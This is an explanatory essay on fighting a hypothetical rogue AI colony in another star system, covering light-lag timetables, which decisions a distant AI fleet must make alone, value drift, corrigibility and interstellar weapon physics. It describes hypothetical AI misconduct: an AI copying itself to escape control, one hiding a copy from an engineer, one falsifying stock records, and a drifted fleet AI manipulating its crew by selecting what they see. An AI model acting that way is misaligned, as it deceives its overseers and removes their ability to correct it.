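# Sending autonomous war fleets against a distant rogue AI colony: light-lag, delegation and value drift

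## The problem of fighting a rogue AI colony from light-years away

A rogue AI colony is a self-sustaining settlement in another star system, run by an AI whose goals its makers reject and cannot change. The case is a thought experiment, since no machine has yet reached another star. But engineers have spent decades designing starships that could build copies of themselves, and AI researchers worry about systems on Earth that stop doing what people want. Suppose that the people who made the colony's AI, or their descendants, want it gone. These people ("home" for short) can send a fleet of ships, weapons and factories commanded by AI systems. They cannot steer the fleet, because a message takes a year to cross each light-year, a delay called light-lag, and the nearest stars are more than four light-years away. Home would therefore have to trust the fleet's AI systems to fight the war, even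 though the AI it made earlier is the reason for the war.

The case rests on two assumptions. The first is that neither ships nor messages can travel faster than light. Quantum entanglement doesn't get around this limit, because entangled particles give matching results but nobody can use the match to send a message. With a faster channel, people at home could command the fleet much as officers now command drones, and most of the difficulty would vanish. The second assumption is that people at home have AI they believe to be aligned, meaning that it pursues what the people it works for intend. Without such AI, no fleet would be worth sending. Their belief could be mistaken, since the colony's makers presumably believed the same about their own AI.

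### How an AI could come to hold another star system

Shipping a whole industrial economy between stars would be prohibitively expensive. The usual proposal is to send a self-replicating probe, which would mine an asteroid or moon at its destination and build a factory there. That factory would build more factories and eventually more probes, which would leave for other stars. Home would only have to build and launch the first probe. Robert Freitas worked out an early engineering design in 1980, with a seed factory of about 443 tons that would spend 500 years enlarging itself before building probes. Probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could spread through the galaxy in as little as 650,000 years, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026).

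Such a probe could found a rogue colony if its makers misjudged its AI before launch, or if the AI changed on the way. An AI that had already escaped control on Earth might also get aboard. Bengio points out in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that an AI on one computer could copy itself to any number of others it has access to. A probe's computer could be one of them.

Some engineers doubt that the probes would work at all. In *What the Comments Taught Me*, Marinko (2026), writing as a metallurgist, doubts that they could achieve closure, the ability to make all their own parts. He calls the parts a machine cannot make "vitamins", and thinks computer chips are the hardest of them. A factory that copies 99% of itself and imports the last 1% stops growing when the imports run out. If a ship carries 100 tonnes of vitamins and each copy needs 5 tonnes, it can make only twenty copies. Ellery (2025)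 is far more optimistic in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, treating self-replication as a near-term technology that may well arrive before starship engines.

If Marinko's gap never closes, the colony depends on a stock of spare parts, and home may only need to wait for them to run out. If somebody has closed the gap, as the definition of a self-sustaining colony requires, home can probably make its fleet self-sustaining too, but the fleet would then be as hard to get rid of as the colony.

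### Why home might want the colony gone

The most obvious worry is that the colony will spread. Armstrong and Sandberg, in *Eternity in six hours*, argue that a civilisation that already spans the stars could fairly easily launch a project to colonise the entire reachable universe. A colony around one star is not yet such a civilisation, but it has started to become one.

Once a rogue colony has launched probes, chasing them looks hopeless. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, considers probes that mutate and begin to hunt other probes. The original probes spread from their home star at top speed, filling a growing disc. The hunters appear later, somewhere inside that disc, and spread in the same way. Because they fly no faster and must also stop to build copies, their disc is always smaller and, in unlimited space,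 never catches the outer edge of the first. *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2019) reaches a similar result by simulation. It applies the Lotka-Volterra equations, the standard ecological model of predators and prey, to a network of stars, and finds that large numbers of prey can persist across the galaxy.

Both studies try to explain why humans see no alien probes, and their hunters arise by accident rather than being built as warships. A purpose-built hunter with better engines might do better. But Wiley's geometry still applies to any pursuer without a speed advantage, so home would have to destroy the colony before it launches probes of its own. After that, destroying the colony would no longer end the threat. This deadline limits the time available to check the fleet's AI before launch.

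Phil Torres's Nautilus essay *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018) lists redirected asteroids, lasers and "sun guns" among the weapons that spacefaring societies might acquire. A reader commenting on Centauri Dreams' *Artificial Intelligence and the Starship* (2019) feared, more specifically, that a star probe able to change its own goals might "throw light-speed rocks back at us". This is a blog comment, not an analysis, but the AI it describes is similar to the one in this case.

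Home might also act to help minds inside the colony that could be suffering, perhaps in enormous numbers. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Brian Tomasik gives a probability of roughly 70% that space colonisation by humans or their successors would cause more suffering than it prevents. He also mentions David Pearce's phrase "cosmic rescue missions", for probes that would relieve the suffering of wild animals on other planets. In a comment on Jordan Stone's 2025 essay *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Aviel Parrack imagines a civilisation that treats eternal torture as a cause for war and launches ships to fight it, but finds the defenders too strong to dislodge.

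These motives call for different kinds of war. To stop the colony from spreading, the home civilization has to destroy factories and launch sites, and it may not care what else it destroys. A rescue mission can't destroy everything, because that would kill the people it was sent to save.

### Alignment, value drift and corrigibility

An AI is aligned when it pursues what its principals, the people it acts for, intend. Suppose a manager asks an AI to keep a warehouse's stock records accurate. An aligned AI would count the boxes, but a misaligned one might, without any malice, edit the figures because it has found that this stops complaints. In testimony reported by The Washington Times (2025), a witness from the research organisation RAND described a misaligned AI as one whose operation is "inconsistent with the intentions of its human designers or operators".

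Value drift occurs when a system's goals change in a way its principals did not want. For example, a probe ordered to keep settlers safe might learn from each accident to restrict them a little more, until sixty years later it keeps them locked indoors. It may never have taken a step that looked like rebellion, and a test on launch day would have found nothing wrong.

A corrigible system lets its principals correct it, retrain it or shut it down. If an engineer sees a corrigible AI deleting the wrong files and tells it to stop, it stops, even if it is quite sure the files are useless. An AI that is not corrigible might finish deleting them first, or hide a copy of itself from the engineer. Much of the safety that corrigibility offers on Earth depends on someone being close enough to notice the mistake. A fleet twenty light-years away could be willing to accept correction and still spend forty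 years doing the wrong thing, because its report would take twenty years to reach home and the reply would take another twenty.

### The argument against trusting a fleet

The difficulty can be put as five premises and a conclusion:

1. The colony is years away at the speed of light.
2. A war there needs faster decisions than home can make.
3. So AI systems in the fleet must make those decisions.
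4. A fleet able to win must be highly capable, and probably able to build more of itself.
5. Nobody can be certain that the fleet's goals will hold.
6. So the campaign may leave behind a second rogue power.

The parts of this argument come from several writers. Joining them into one argument about a war fleet is an inference.

The first premise is that interstellar distances make both travel and communication slow. Torres uses the example of Gliese 581 d, a reported planet 20.4 light-years away. (Astronomers now doubt that the planet exists, though the star Gliese 581 does.) If a ship had left in 2018 at a quarter of light speed, it would arrive around 2098, and people on Earth would hear of its safe arrival around 2118, a century after the launch order.

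Torres illustrates the second premise with a police force that takes three weeks to answer a call about a robbery, too late to help the person being robbed. Stone reaches something like the third premise when considering how a superintelligence might watch over a whole galaxy. Because of the delays, the job would probably require many superintelligences, coordinated but acting independently. Neither point shows that the fleet must decide everything, since home can settle what counts as victory before the fleet leaves. In the first step of its task, home works out how much is left for the fleet to decide by sorting the decisions home can make from those it cannot.

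The fourth premise is the most likely to fail. The fleet would be given factories because the colony keeps growing while the fleet is in transit. In the Gliese example, news of the trouble takes 20 years to reach home, and the fleet takes another 80 to arrive. By then, on Freitas's schedule, the colony would be a fifth of the way through its 500 years of growth. One of Marinko's readers prefers a factory that grows by 1% a day, doubling every 70 days. After a century, or more than 500 doublings, it would on paper have many times the mass of the observable universe, so a shortage of material or vitamins would have stopped its growth long before. The fleet might meet a half-built mine or an entire industrialised star system, and home would have to equip it without knowing which.

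However, a fast enough projectile might defeat a small or fragile colony, and it would need no factories and very little judgement. Home tests the fourth premise when it chooses which force to send. If a simple weapon is enough, the argument becomes much weaker.

If a simple weapon is not enough, home faces a problem that Ellery raises about self-replicating probes. Such a probe needs a sufficiently capable AI, he notes, and its makers must also constrain that AI's broader ability to do harm. This is more awkward for a war fleet, which must be able to do harm to serve its purpose, than for a survey probe, which can go unarmed.

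The fifth premise is true but proves little. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Governments have, however, sent human generals abroad without being certain of them either. Home needs to know how likely the fleet is to go wrong, and over what span of time. Writing the orders, keeping the fleet's goals fixed and checking its loyalty all affect that risk. If all three steps went well enough, the premise would still be true but would hardly matter. If home built the probe that became the colony, it has already misjudged one machine of this kind, and it should take that into account when it estimates the risk.

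The conclusion depends heavily on the word "may". Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) finds the same weakness in a longer academic paper by Torres. In the post's summary, Torres argues that peace between colonies needs a Leviathan, Hobbes's name for an authority strong enough to keep everyone in order, but that distance, the divergence of species and future weapons make an interstellar Leviathan impossible. Torres concludes that if humans colonise space, they cannot avoid the possibility of catastrophic war. The post objects that nearly anything is possible, and that people who argue this way should explain how probable a disaster must be before anyone should act on it.

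That complaint applies here too. The risk that a fire engine may run somebody over on the way to a fire is not enough reason to keep it in the station. Likewise, before home decides against sending the fleet because it may leave a second rogue power, it has to compare that risk with what the colony will do if left alone, which is the last step of the task. The same post asks why anyone should care what the neighbours are doing 200 light-years away, which is a fair question if they are quiet, but the distance is less reassuring if they are building probes.

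### What others have written

Very little has been written about fighting a rogue AI colony from light-years away. The closest work is about keeping order among human settlements, and writers on that subject disagree about whether the danger is real. Milan Cirkovic, replying to Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calls the Hobbesian picture "largely flawed and unpersuasive" and worries more that scepticism about colonization will delay or prevent a good future in space. Stone takes the danger seriously and wants governance to spread ahead of the settlers, or at least along with them. A commenter called Buck, replying to Stone, expects people to find some solution, such as AI monitors that travel with the settlers and stop them from breaking the law.

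These plans all aim at prevention. If prevention fails, home faces a rogue AI colony, and the monitor itself may be what failed. Stone later remarked, in February 2026, that an AI enforcing rules across a galaxy could itself suffer value drift. An anonymous forum commenter similarly suggests that if an AI has spread to many stars and its node at one of them rebels, the central AI may have no way to reassert its authority. Even an AI dealing with copies of itself would then have the same problem as home.

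Existing work on fighting a rogue AI is set on Earth. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse to disable electronics, a shutdown of the global Internet, and the release of specialised AI tools against the rogue. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and identifying the attacker emerged as a key need. That would be less of a problem with a distant colony, whose location is already known. But the colony has no Internet that people at home could shut down, and a pulse weapon would first have to travel light-years to reach it. Of Vermeer's options, the specialised AI is the easiest to imagine sending, and once it is under way nobody at home can supervise it in real time.

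## Working out which decisions cannot be made at home

Home loses control of the fleet gradually, at a rate that depends on the distance to the colony (D) and the fleet's speed (v). In the formulas, c is the speed of light. The dates below are counted from launch on home's clocks, with the fleet's speed held constant for simplicity.

### The timetable

The fleet reaches the colony D/v after launch. Its first report of the battle takes another D/c to get home, so people there learn at D/v + D/c how the fighting began. If they reply at once, their reply reaches the colony at D/v + 2D/c.

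Home can also send orders while the fleet is in flight. An order takes D/c to reach the colony, so it must leave home within D/v − D/c of the fleet's launch to arrive no later than the fleet. This period is the recall window.

For a colony ten light-years away, the formulas give these dates:

| Fleet speed | Fleet arrives | Home hears of the battle | Home's reply lands | Recall window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
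| 0.1c | year 100 | year 110 | year 120 | 90 years |
| 0.5c | year 20 | year 30 | year 40 | 10 years |
| 0.9c | year 11.1 | year 21.1 | year 31.1 | 1.1 years |
| 0.99c | year 10.1 | year 20.1 | year 30.1 | 37 days |

Even inside the window, a recall is slow because the fleet is flying away from the message. An order that leaves home t years after launch reaches the fleet t/(1 − v/c) years after launch, where v is the fleet's speed and c is the speed of light. At half the speed of light, an order sent five years after launch arrives ten years after launch. At 0.99c, an order sent one day after launch arrives on day 100, and the acknowledgement reaches home on day 199.

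Real ships need time to speed up and slow down. Messerschmitt, Morrison and colleagues (2023), in *Timing relationships and resulting communications challenges in relativistic travel*, work out the delays for a ship that accelerates at one g (the strength of gravity on Earth) for half the trip and brakes at the same rate for the other half. However long the trip, only messages sent from home in the first two years or so reach the ship before it lands. A crew travelling 1,000 light-years would receive about 1.9 years of broadcasts from home during a voyage of 13.5 years on their own clocks. The paper concludes that the ship must control itself for most of the mission.

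Messerschmitt and colleagues also point out that gentler acceleration would keep the channel open longer. At a tenth of a g, the same equations of motion give a recall window of about 19 years on the 1,000-light-year trip instead of 1.9, and the fleet arrives in year 1,019 instead of year 1,002. The tradeoff is very good at that distance but much worse over ten light-years, where the window grows from about 2 years to 12 but the voyage also grows from about 12 years to 22.

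However fast the fleet flies, the latest order it can have on arrival is based on a view of the colony that is 2D/c old, where D is the distance from home to the colony. The order took D/c to reach the fleet, and the light that people at home saw when they sent it had taken D/c to reach them. At ten light-years, the view is 20 years old. If the fleet flies at half the speed of light, that view shows the colony as it was on launch day. At 0.9c, it shows the colony as it was almost nine years before launch.

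Speed does change how long the colony has to prepare. The fleet's travel time, D/v, is the light's travel time, D/c, plus the recall window, so each extra year in which home can recall the fleet gives the colony another year to grow. It also gives the colony another year of warning if it notices the launch, because the flash of the engines arrives D/c after launch and the fleet arrives one recall window later. A colony that misses the launch may still see the fleet brake. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes the blogger Beren Millidge, who notes that a braking ship points its exhaust at its destination, which reveals its approach. Millidge was writing about wars between galaxies, but a rocket must also point its exhaust forward to stop at a nearby star.

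### What the colony does in the meantime

Nobody knows how fast such a colony would grow, so the numbers here rest on assumptions. Suppose that home's observations on launch day show the colony using one gigawatt, about the output of a large power station, and that its energy use doubles every year until it captures the whole output of its star. If the star is like the Sun, with an output of roughly 4 × 10²⁶ watts, the colony would reach that limit after 58 doublings. Around a red dwarf with a hundredth of the Sun's output, it would reach the limit only seven doublings sooner, so the choice of star makes little difference.

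When a fleet travelling at speed v reaches a colony at distance D, the colony is D/v + D/c years older than it appeared from home on launch day. If the colony is ten light-years away and doubles in size every year, a fleet flying at half the speed of light meets a colony that has grown for 30 years and is about a billion times larger. At 0.99c, the colony has grown for about 20 years and is about a million times larger. The slower fleet gives home ten years in which a recall order can still reach it before it arrives, but the colony it meets is about a thousand times larger.

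If the doubling time is five years, however, the slow fleet meets a colony 64 times larger than in the picture and the fast fleet meets one 16 times larger. Home might well accept a colony four times larger in exchange for ten more years to discover a mistake. As a rule, each doubling time that home adds to the recall window doubles the size of the colony the fleet meets, so home needs a good estimate of the doubling time before choosing a speed. It may not get one, because home cannot work out a growth rate from a single picture, and a colony short of the parts it cannot make may grow quickly for a while and then stop.

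Every delay grows in proportion to distance. A fleet sent 100 light-years at half the speed of light arrives in year 200, home learns of its arrival in year 300, and the reply reaches the fleet in year 400. The recall window is 100 years. For a target 1,000 light-years away, all these figures are ten times larger. At 0.99c, the recall window is about one year for the nearer target and ten years for the farther one.

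The longer windows are less reassuring than they look, because home's last order now rests on a view of the colony that is 200 or 2,000 years old. A colony 100 light-years away that doubles every year reaches its ceiling decades before home sees it at one gigawatt. If it doubles every five years, it takes about 290 years to grow from one gigawatt to its ceiling. A fleet travelling at 0.99c arrives 201 years into that growth, when the colony is still far below the ceiling, but a fleet at half the speed of light arrives just after the colony has reached it. At 1,000 light-years, both fleets arrive far too late. By then the colony has also had centuries to launch probes, and home's deadline for stopping the spread has almost certainly passed.

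The fleet's information about the colony becomes more current as it flies. Halfway to a colony ten light-years away, its telescopes show the colony as it was five years ago, and on arrival the delay is gone. On this trip, a fleet travelling at 0.99c sees 20 years of the colony's history in about 17 months on its own clocks. It receives only 37 days of news from home in that time, so when it arrives, its latest news from its government is about ten years old.

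The fleet can report what it sees, but home can rarely answer in time. If the fleet travels at half the speed of light, only reports sent in the first third of the voyage can get an answer before the battle. The fleet has to interpret everything it sees after that by itself.

### Sorting the decisions

A decision can stay at home if the facts it depends on will still be true 2D/c later. This rule is an inference from the timetable, but it fits how military planners approach autonomy. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* examines which of a military AI system's functions are autonomous, within what limits, and how those limits will work in practice, rather than classifying the whole system as autonomous or not.

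People at home can keep the decision to launch and the choice of broad aims, such as whether to destroy the colony or only stop it from building probes. The aims depend mostly on what those people value, which they can work out without observing the colony.

Home can also keep the power to recall the fleet early in the voyage, which is most useful when the reason for a recall arises at home. A new government might oppose the war, or engineers might find a fault in the fleet's AI. Centauri Dreams describes a story by Stephen Baxter in which a starship's AI has a twin on Earth that engineers can study if the ship has problems. Home could keep a twin of the fleet's AI for the same purpose. If engineers found a fault in the twin in year 3, a warning would reach a half-light-speed fleet in year 6, 14 years before it arrived. The warning would not catch a 0.99c fleet, which would reach the colony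 almost three years before the warning did.

Home has to share other decisions with the fleet, which makes the final judgment. Home can write conditional orders, such as sparing the colony if it has dismantled its launchers, but the fleet has to judge whether the condition holds. It may not be obvious whether a half-finished ring around a moon is a launcher or a telescope. Home can also send new information about the colony until the window closes, but the fleet will usually have seen something more recent and must decide which to act on.

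Home must leave the choice of targets and tactics to the fleet, because its instructions would rely on information at least 20 years old. 80,000 Hours' *War in space* argues, in its discussion of war between galaxies, that a civilisation that spreads out and moves at random is extremely hard to hit from afar. A colony around one star has less room to hide, but it could easily move a factory in 20 years.

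The fleet has to decide by itself whether to accept a truce, as admirals had to before the telegraph. Suppose the colony is ten light-years away and offers to surrender on the day the fleet arrives. If the fleet asks home what to do, the answer comes 20 years later. A colony that doubles every year could grow a millionfold in that time, so it could offer a truce just to stall.

The hardest judgement is whether the colony has changed. Its AI may have abandoned the goals that alarmed people at home, or people living there may have taken control of it. Only the fleet is close enough to look. But there may no longer be any reason for the war if the colony has changed, and people at home would be leaving that judgement to a machine of the same general kind as the one they are fighting.

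*Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027*, published in The Space Review, proposes a rule for military satellites under which people may delegate operational independence to a weapon but never strategic authority. It calls for doctrine to set the thresholds beyond which a machine may act alone, and for hardware locks to enforce them. The rule is workable for a satellite near Earth but not for a fleet ten light-years away, because accepting a surrender is a strategic decision on any ordinary meaning of the word, and people at home can't make it in time.

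The essay also proposes "deferred accountability", under which the machine records every decision so that its commanders can audit it once contact returns. A fleet could do this, but commanders at home would read the log ten years after the events. That might help them decide whether to trust the next fleet, but it would be too late to stop this one.

The law has the same gap. Haqq-Misra (2023), in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, notes that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to give private organisations in space "authorization and continuing supervision". Authorization happens before launch, so distance doesn't affect it. What continuing supervision would mean on a long mission is unclear, and he thinks communication delays may make some autonomy inevitable. (On a strict reading, he adds, the treaty bans all weapons beyond Earth orbit, which would settle the matter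 of the fleet rather quickly.)

### Spacecraft that already decide for themselves

For decades, engineers have had to give up some decisions because of distance, though on a much smaller scale. A signal takes roughly 4 to 24 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody can steer a rover there with a joystick. An essay in The Space Review describes the effect of this delay as "Command becomes anticipation." According to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), human drivers have planned rover routes for 28 years as chains of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and sent each plan to the rover to carry out.

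Of two recent changes to how the Perseverance rover is run, only one moved decisions to Mars. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) reports that since October 2023 software on the rover has adjusted the rover's schedule on the spot, using current conditions and the time each task really takes. This software has raised the rover's scientific productivity by more than 10%, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026). In the other change, which Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes, engineers used the AI model Claude in December 2025 to plot a path of about 400 metres through a field of rocks. Claude did work that people used to do, but on Earth, where engineers could look at the plan before sending it.

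A war fleet needs far more of the second kind of delegation. The planner on Perseverance can reschedule a task, but it doesn't choose the mission's purpose.

Voyager 1 is a better example of the delays that real distance causes. When it passed one light-day from Earth on 18 November 2026, a fault had left it sending a carrier signal with no data since 14 November, as Jspace News' *Voyager 1 passed one light-day amid a data outage* (2026) reports. "We can't do anything fast," said the project manager, Suzanne Dodd, in Foust (2026), *Light-day journey*. Any test takes two days, one for the command to go out and one for the result to come back.

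The probe therefore has to protect itself. According to NASA, if the probe draws too much power, its fault protection system switches off whatever it doesn't need to keep flying, and engineers may take days or weeks to find out why. In October 2026 the probe lost contact with Earth for about 48 hours, then restored contact without help.

Engineers can still repair Voyager 1 from Earth, though slowly. After a similar fault in November 2023, they had it working normally by June 2024 (Tangermann, 2026, *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day*). Those seven months allowed time for roughly a hundred exchanges with the spacecraft. The same number of exchanges with a fleet ten light-years away would take 2,000 years.

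Starship designers accepted long ago that some decisions must be made on board. Project Daedalus, a British study from the 1970s, planned a probe that would fly past Barnard's Star with no intervention from Earth, according to Centauri Dreams. Daedalus only had to look after itself and take measurements, but a war fleet might also have to decide whether to accept a truce.

### Relay stations and nearer commanders

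Relay stations along the route would strengthen the signal, so the fleet could send detailed pictures instead of a few numbers. But they would not give home its control back, because a message that passes through fifty relays still takes at least D/c to arrive. The recall window would stay the same.

A human command post near the colony is a better idea. For the fleet to get an answer within a day, the post would have to be within half a light-day of it, about three times Neptune's distance from the Sun. People there could consider a surrender offer overnight, and could study the colony and judge whether it had changed. These are the decisions that people at home would least like to leave to an AI. However, a colony that can build spacecraft could reach the post.

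The command post would not return tactical decisions to people. Machines would have to handle fast combat even if the commander were in the next orbit, because people need time to look at a screen, work out what is happening and get approval. The Space Review's essay on military satellites gives the example of a satellite in geosynchronous orbit with seconds to dodge an attacker. It blames a "massive" signal delay for keeping the decision from people on the ground, but a radio signal covers that distance in about 0.12 seconds, far less time than the people would need.

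The commanders also have to get there, and they would do better to travel alongside the fleet than to follow it. Messerschmitt and colleagues consider two ships that leave at different times and keep accelerating at one g. If the command ship left six months after the fleet, its orders would catch the fleet only if it sent them in about the first eight months of its own voyage. After that, it would still receive the fleet's messages, but its replies could not reach the fleet while both ships kept accelerating.

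If they do, the power to decide has passed to the crew, who are as far from home as the AI is. At half the speed of light, a ten-light-year trip takes about 17 years on the crew's clocks, so the people briefed at home could still be in charge on arrival. A 100-light-year trip takes 173 years. The commanders on arrival would be descendants of those who left, and their values might have drifted as well. Haqq-Misra warns that such missions would need unprecedented ways of passing management and expertise from one generation to the next.

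Even the original crew would see the colony mainly through the fleet's sensors and read about it in summaries written by the fleet's AI. If that AI's goals had drifted, it could get the crew to approve almost anything by choosing what to show them. The crew should at least bring a telescope that the AI does not control.

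## Choosing weapons and how much judgement each needs

How much judgement the home civilisation must delegate depends on which weapons it sends. In November 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge worked out how two neighbouring galaxies might fight a war under known physics. He found three weapons worth considering: beams of light, fast projectiles, and ships that brake and settle. Rob Wiblin presented the analysis for 80,000 Hours in 2026. The analysis assumes that both sides have run out of useful things to invent and that each uses the energy of every star in its galaxy. Under those assumptions the war is strongly defence-dominant: defending takes far fewer resources than attacking successfully.

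Home and the colony are far closer together than two galaxies, and one may be much stronger than the other, but they would still choose among the same three weapons. Millidge considers who would win but not who would give the orders, so the links here between weapons and delegation are inferences from how each weapon works.

### Beams fired from home

The beam comes from a very large laser, or from many lasers firing in step, and all the machinery stays at home. The colony gets no warning, because no signal can travel faster than the beam. Planets and moons are easy targets because their orbits are predictable years ahead.

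Even a perfect beam spreads as it travels. At distance D it covers a spot of radius

r = 1.22 λD/A,

where λ is the wavelength and A is the width of the mirror or laser array. With infrared light of one micron and an array 1,000 km wide, the spot at ten light-years has a radius of about 115 km. The Earth is about 55 times wider than that, so the focus is sharp enough. Power is more of a problem. To light the spot as brightly as the Sun lights the Earth, home would need about 57 terawatts, roughly three times what humanity uses now. To melt steel there it would need about 40,000 terawatts, so the weapon only suits a home with a great deal of industry in space.

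The colony's best answer is to keep moving. Home's pictures are 20 years out of date by the time the beam arrives, so home has to guess where the target has gone. Suppose a factory in open space accelerates at one millionth of a metre per second squared. A million-tonne factory would need a thrust of about 1,000 newtons for this, which is the weight of a heavy man. In 20 years, or 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds, it moves

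½at² ≈ 2 × 10¹¹ metres.

That is about 1.3 astronomical units (AU), where one AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun. If the factory is orbiting a star, the thrust shifts it about three times as far along its path, because it also changes how long each orbit takes. A factory one AU from its star could be on the other side of the star when the beam arrives.

To hit everywhere the factory might be, home would have to cover a disc with a radius of 1.3 AU, which has room for about three trillion of the 115 km spots. If home widened the beam to fill the disc and put the Sun's entire output into it, the light reaching the factory would be only a little over twice as intense as sunlight at the Earth. Anders Sandberg, a co-author of *Eternity in six hours*, made a similar point to Wiblin in 2023. He said that a focused beam from a shell of lasers around a star could boil away planets many light-years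 off, but if the beam were wide enough to cover a whole solar system, the people there would only see a beautiful bright star.

A beam needs no judgement at the target, because home makes every decision before firing. But the recall window is zero, so home can't call the beam back even if a message of surrender arrives the next morning.

### Relativistic kill vehicles

A relativistic kill vehicle is a projectile that hits its target at a large fraction of the speed of light, fast enough to destroy it without an explosive. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, calculates the kinetic energy of one tonne at various speeds and, for comparison, puts the world's nuclear stockpile at 6.5 gigatons of TNT. The table extends his calculations to 0.9c and adds how much warning a colony would get if it first saw the projectile 20 AU away, about as far as Uranus is from the Sun.

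| Speed | Energy of one tonne | Warning from 20 AU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 0.1 gigatons | 25 hours |
| 0.5c | 3.3 gigatons | 2.8 hours |
| 0.9c | 28 gigatons | 18 minutes |
| 0.99c | 131 gigatons | 100 seconds |

The distance of 20 AU is based on Korhonen's estimate that a telescope as sensitive as Hubble might detect a large, unstealthy starship heading for the Earth at 0.12c when it was 10 to 20 AU away. A kill vehicle would be harder to detect because it would be smaller and its makers would try to hide it.

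Unlike a beam, a kill vehicle can carry sensors and correct its aim on the way in, so it can hit moving targets. It also has to choose among targets well before impact. Suppose it flies at half the speed of light and its thrusters can push it sideways at 10 km per second. To switch between two factories one AU apart, it must start turning about six months before impact, when its pictures of the colony are three months old. Commanders at home can't make that choice, because their pictures are 20 years old.

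The vehicle can decide to spare its target much later. If it is heading for the centre of an Earth-sized planet, it only has to move about 6,400 km sideways to miss, so with the same thrusters it could swerve as late as 11 minutes before impact. Home could therefore give it a short list of targets and a condition for turning away. This is a narrow task compared with a war fleet's, but a mistake could kill everyone on a planet.

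Extra speed shortens the warning but makes steering harder. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (Reiss and Feng, 2025) considers vessels on which time runs 10,000 times slower than outside. If such a vessel accelerates sideways at 1 g, it moves less than 50,000 km off its line in a year. Signals it sends at the start of that year arrive only 0.15 seconds before it does. A kill vehicle this fast would be much like a beam, because it would give almost no warning and could barely follow a moving target. It would also be easy to wreck if the colony knew its path. Reiss and Feng calculate that a 100 kg object in its path would strike it with about the energy of the impact associated with the end of the dinosaurs.

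At ordinary relativistic speeds, the defender only has to make the projectile miss. Wiblin describes lasers that melt its surface, which blinds its sensors and pushes it off course, and clouds of dust laid along the likely approaches. Blinding the sensors matters as much as the push, because a projectile with working sensors can steer back on course.

An anonymous critique of Millidge's physics, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, objects that pushing a projectile off course takes a lot of energy. It estimates that a defender would need about 10²⁰ joules to make a million-tonne projectile miss by 100 km if the push began when the projectile was one light-hour away. That estimate assumes 4,000 seconds of pushing, the time the projectile takes to cover the distance at 0.9c. But the light that reveals the projectile takes 3,600 seconds to reach the defender, which leaves only 400. The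 defender then has to push at least ten times as hard, which takes about 10²¹ joules. Even so, the defence uses only about a hundred-thousandth of the roughly 10²⁶ joules the attacker used for the launch.

### Ships that stop and build

An invasion ship needs far more fuel because it has to slow down when it arrives. Suppose a rocket burns nine tonnes of fuel to bring one tonne up to speed. Stopping that tonne takes another nine, and bringing all ten up to speed takes 90, for a total of 99. Home could save most of that fuel by launching the ship with lasers, so that it carries only what it needs for braking. The critique of Millidge adds that a magnetic sail could brake against the thin gas in space without burning anything, though the sail would glow while braking. A reader of Wiblin's transcript suggests that light sails would be harder to see than rocket exhaust. That may well be true,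 but the ship would need a source of light to brake against, such as the colony's own star.

An invading ship has to mine, build factories and grow under fire, while the colony already has its industry in place. Wiblin calls invasion the least promising of the three attacks, at least early in a war, because the ships are complicated and a modest laser could break them. He thinks they might become useful once beams and projectiles have badly weakened the defender.

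However, a force inside the system can see where targets are and hit them, which no weapon from home can do. A laser one light-hour away has a delay of two hours, and in that time the factory that drifted 1.3 AU during a 20-year delay moves only about 26 metres.

They can also look for survivors. Korhonen argues that an attacker who wants lasting safety must destroy every survivor who might rebuild and retaliate, and would probably have to leave automated sentinels behind to do it. In his example, 5,000 human survivors grow to seven billion in little more than 700 years at a growth rate of 1%, though that figure fits 2%, and at 1% it would take about 1,400 years. Machines could recover much faster. If a strike destroys 99.9% of a colony that doubles every year, the colony is back to its old size in ten years. If it is ten light-years away, home sees the explosions only then. A second beam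 fired that day would take another ten years to arrive, and by then the colony would be a thousand times larger than when it was first hit.

So if home wants to be sure that nothing survives, it has to send a force that can search a whole planetary system, tell a dead factory from a dormant one, keep looking for decades, and decide when to stop. The force also needs the freedom to build, because a few ships can't watch every asteroid. Home has to trust these machines with more than it would any other weapon.

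Sandberg told Wiblin that an attacker who knows less has to use more energy. An attacker who knows exactly what the enemy thinks can write a persuasive letter, one who knows only where the enemy is can aim a laser, and one who doesn't know even that has to blow up the whole neighbourhood. Home's information about the colony is always out of date, so home can save energy only by sending something that gathers better information on arrival and acts on it.

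Sandberg also suspects that information weapons, such as computer viruses and very clever ideas, may be the most dangerous ones in future wars. A metal projectile travelling at half the speed of light can't be persuaded, but an invading AI might be, because it has to study the colony closely and could be exposed to whatever the colony chooses to show it.

### Whether the defender really has the advantage

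Gwern's essay *Colder Wars* argues that attackers would have the advantage in space. They can come from any direction, and a moon thrown at nearly the speed of light would arrive shortly after any warning of it. Breaking the moon up at the last minute would not help, since the pieces would together carry the same energy. Attackers could also dig lasers into an asteroid to protect it on the way. The attack would succeed even if the defenders won every exchange with those lasers, so long as the asteroid survived until it hit.

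When Wiblin raised a version of this argument, Sandberg replied that it works against planets, because everybody knows where a planet will be. A space habitat that adjusts its orbit now and then might be 100 metres from its expected position, and the asteroid could miss it completely. Contrary to a common objection, a colony that constantly moves at random can dodge an unguided weapon without seeing it coming. It does need warning of a guided weapon, but the fastest projectiles have the least guidance.

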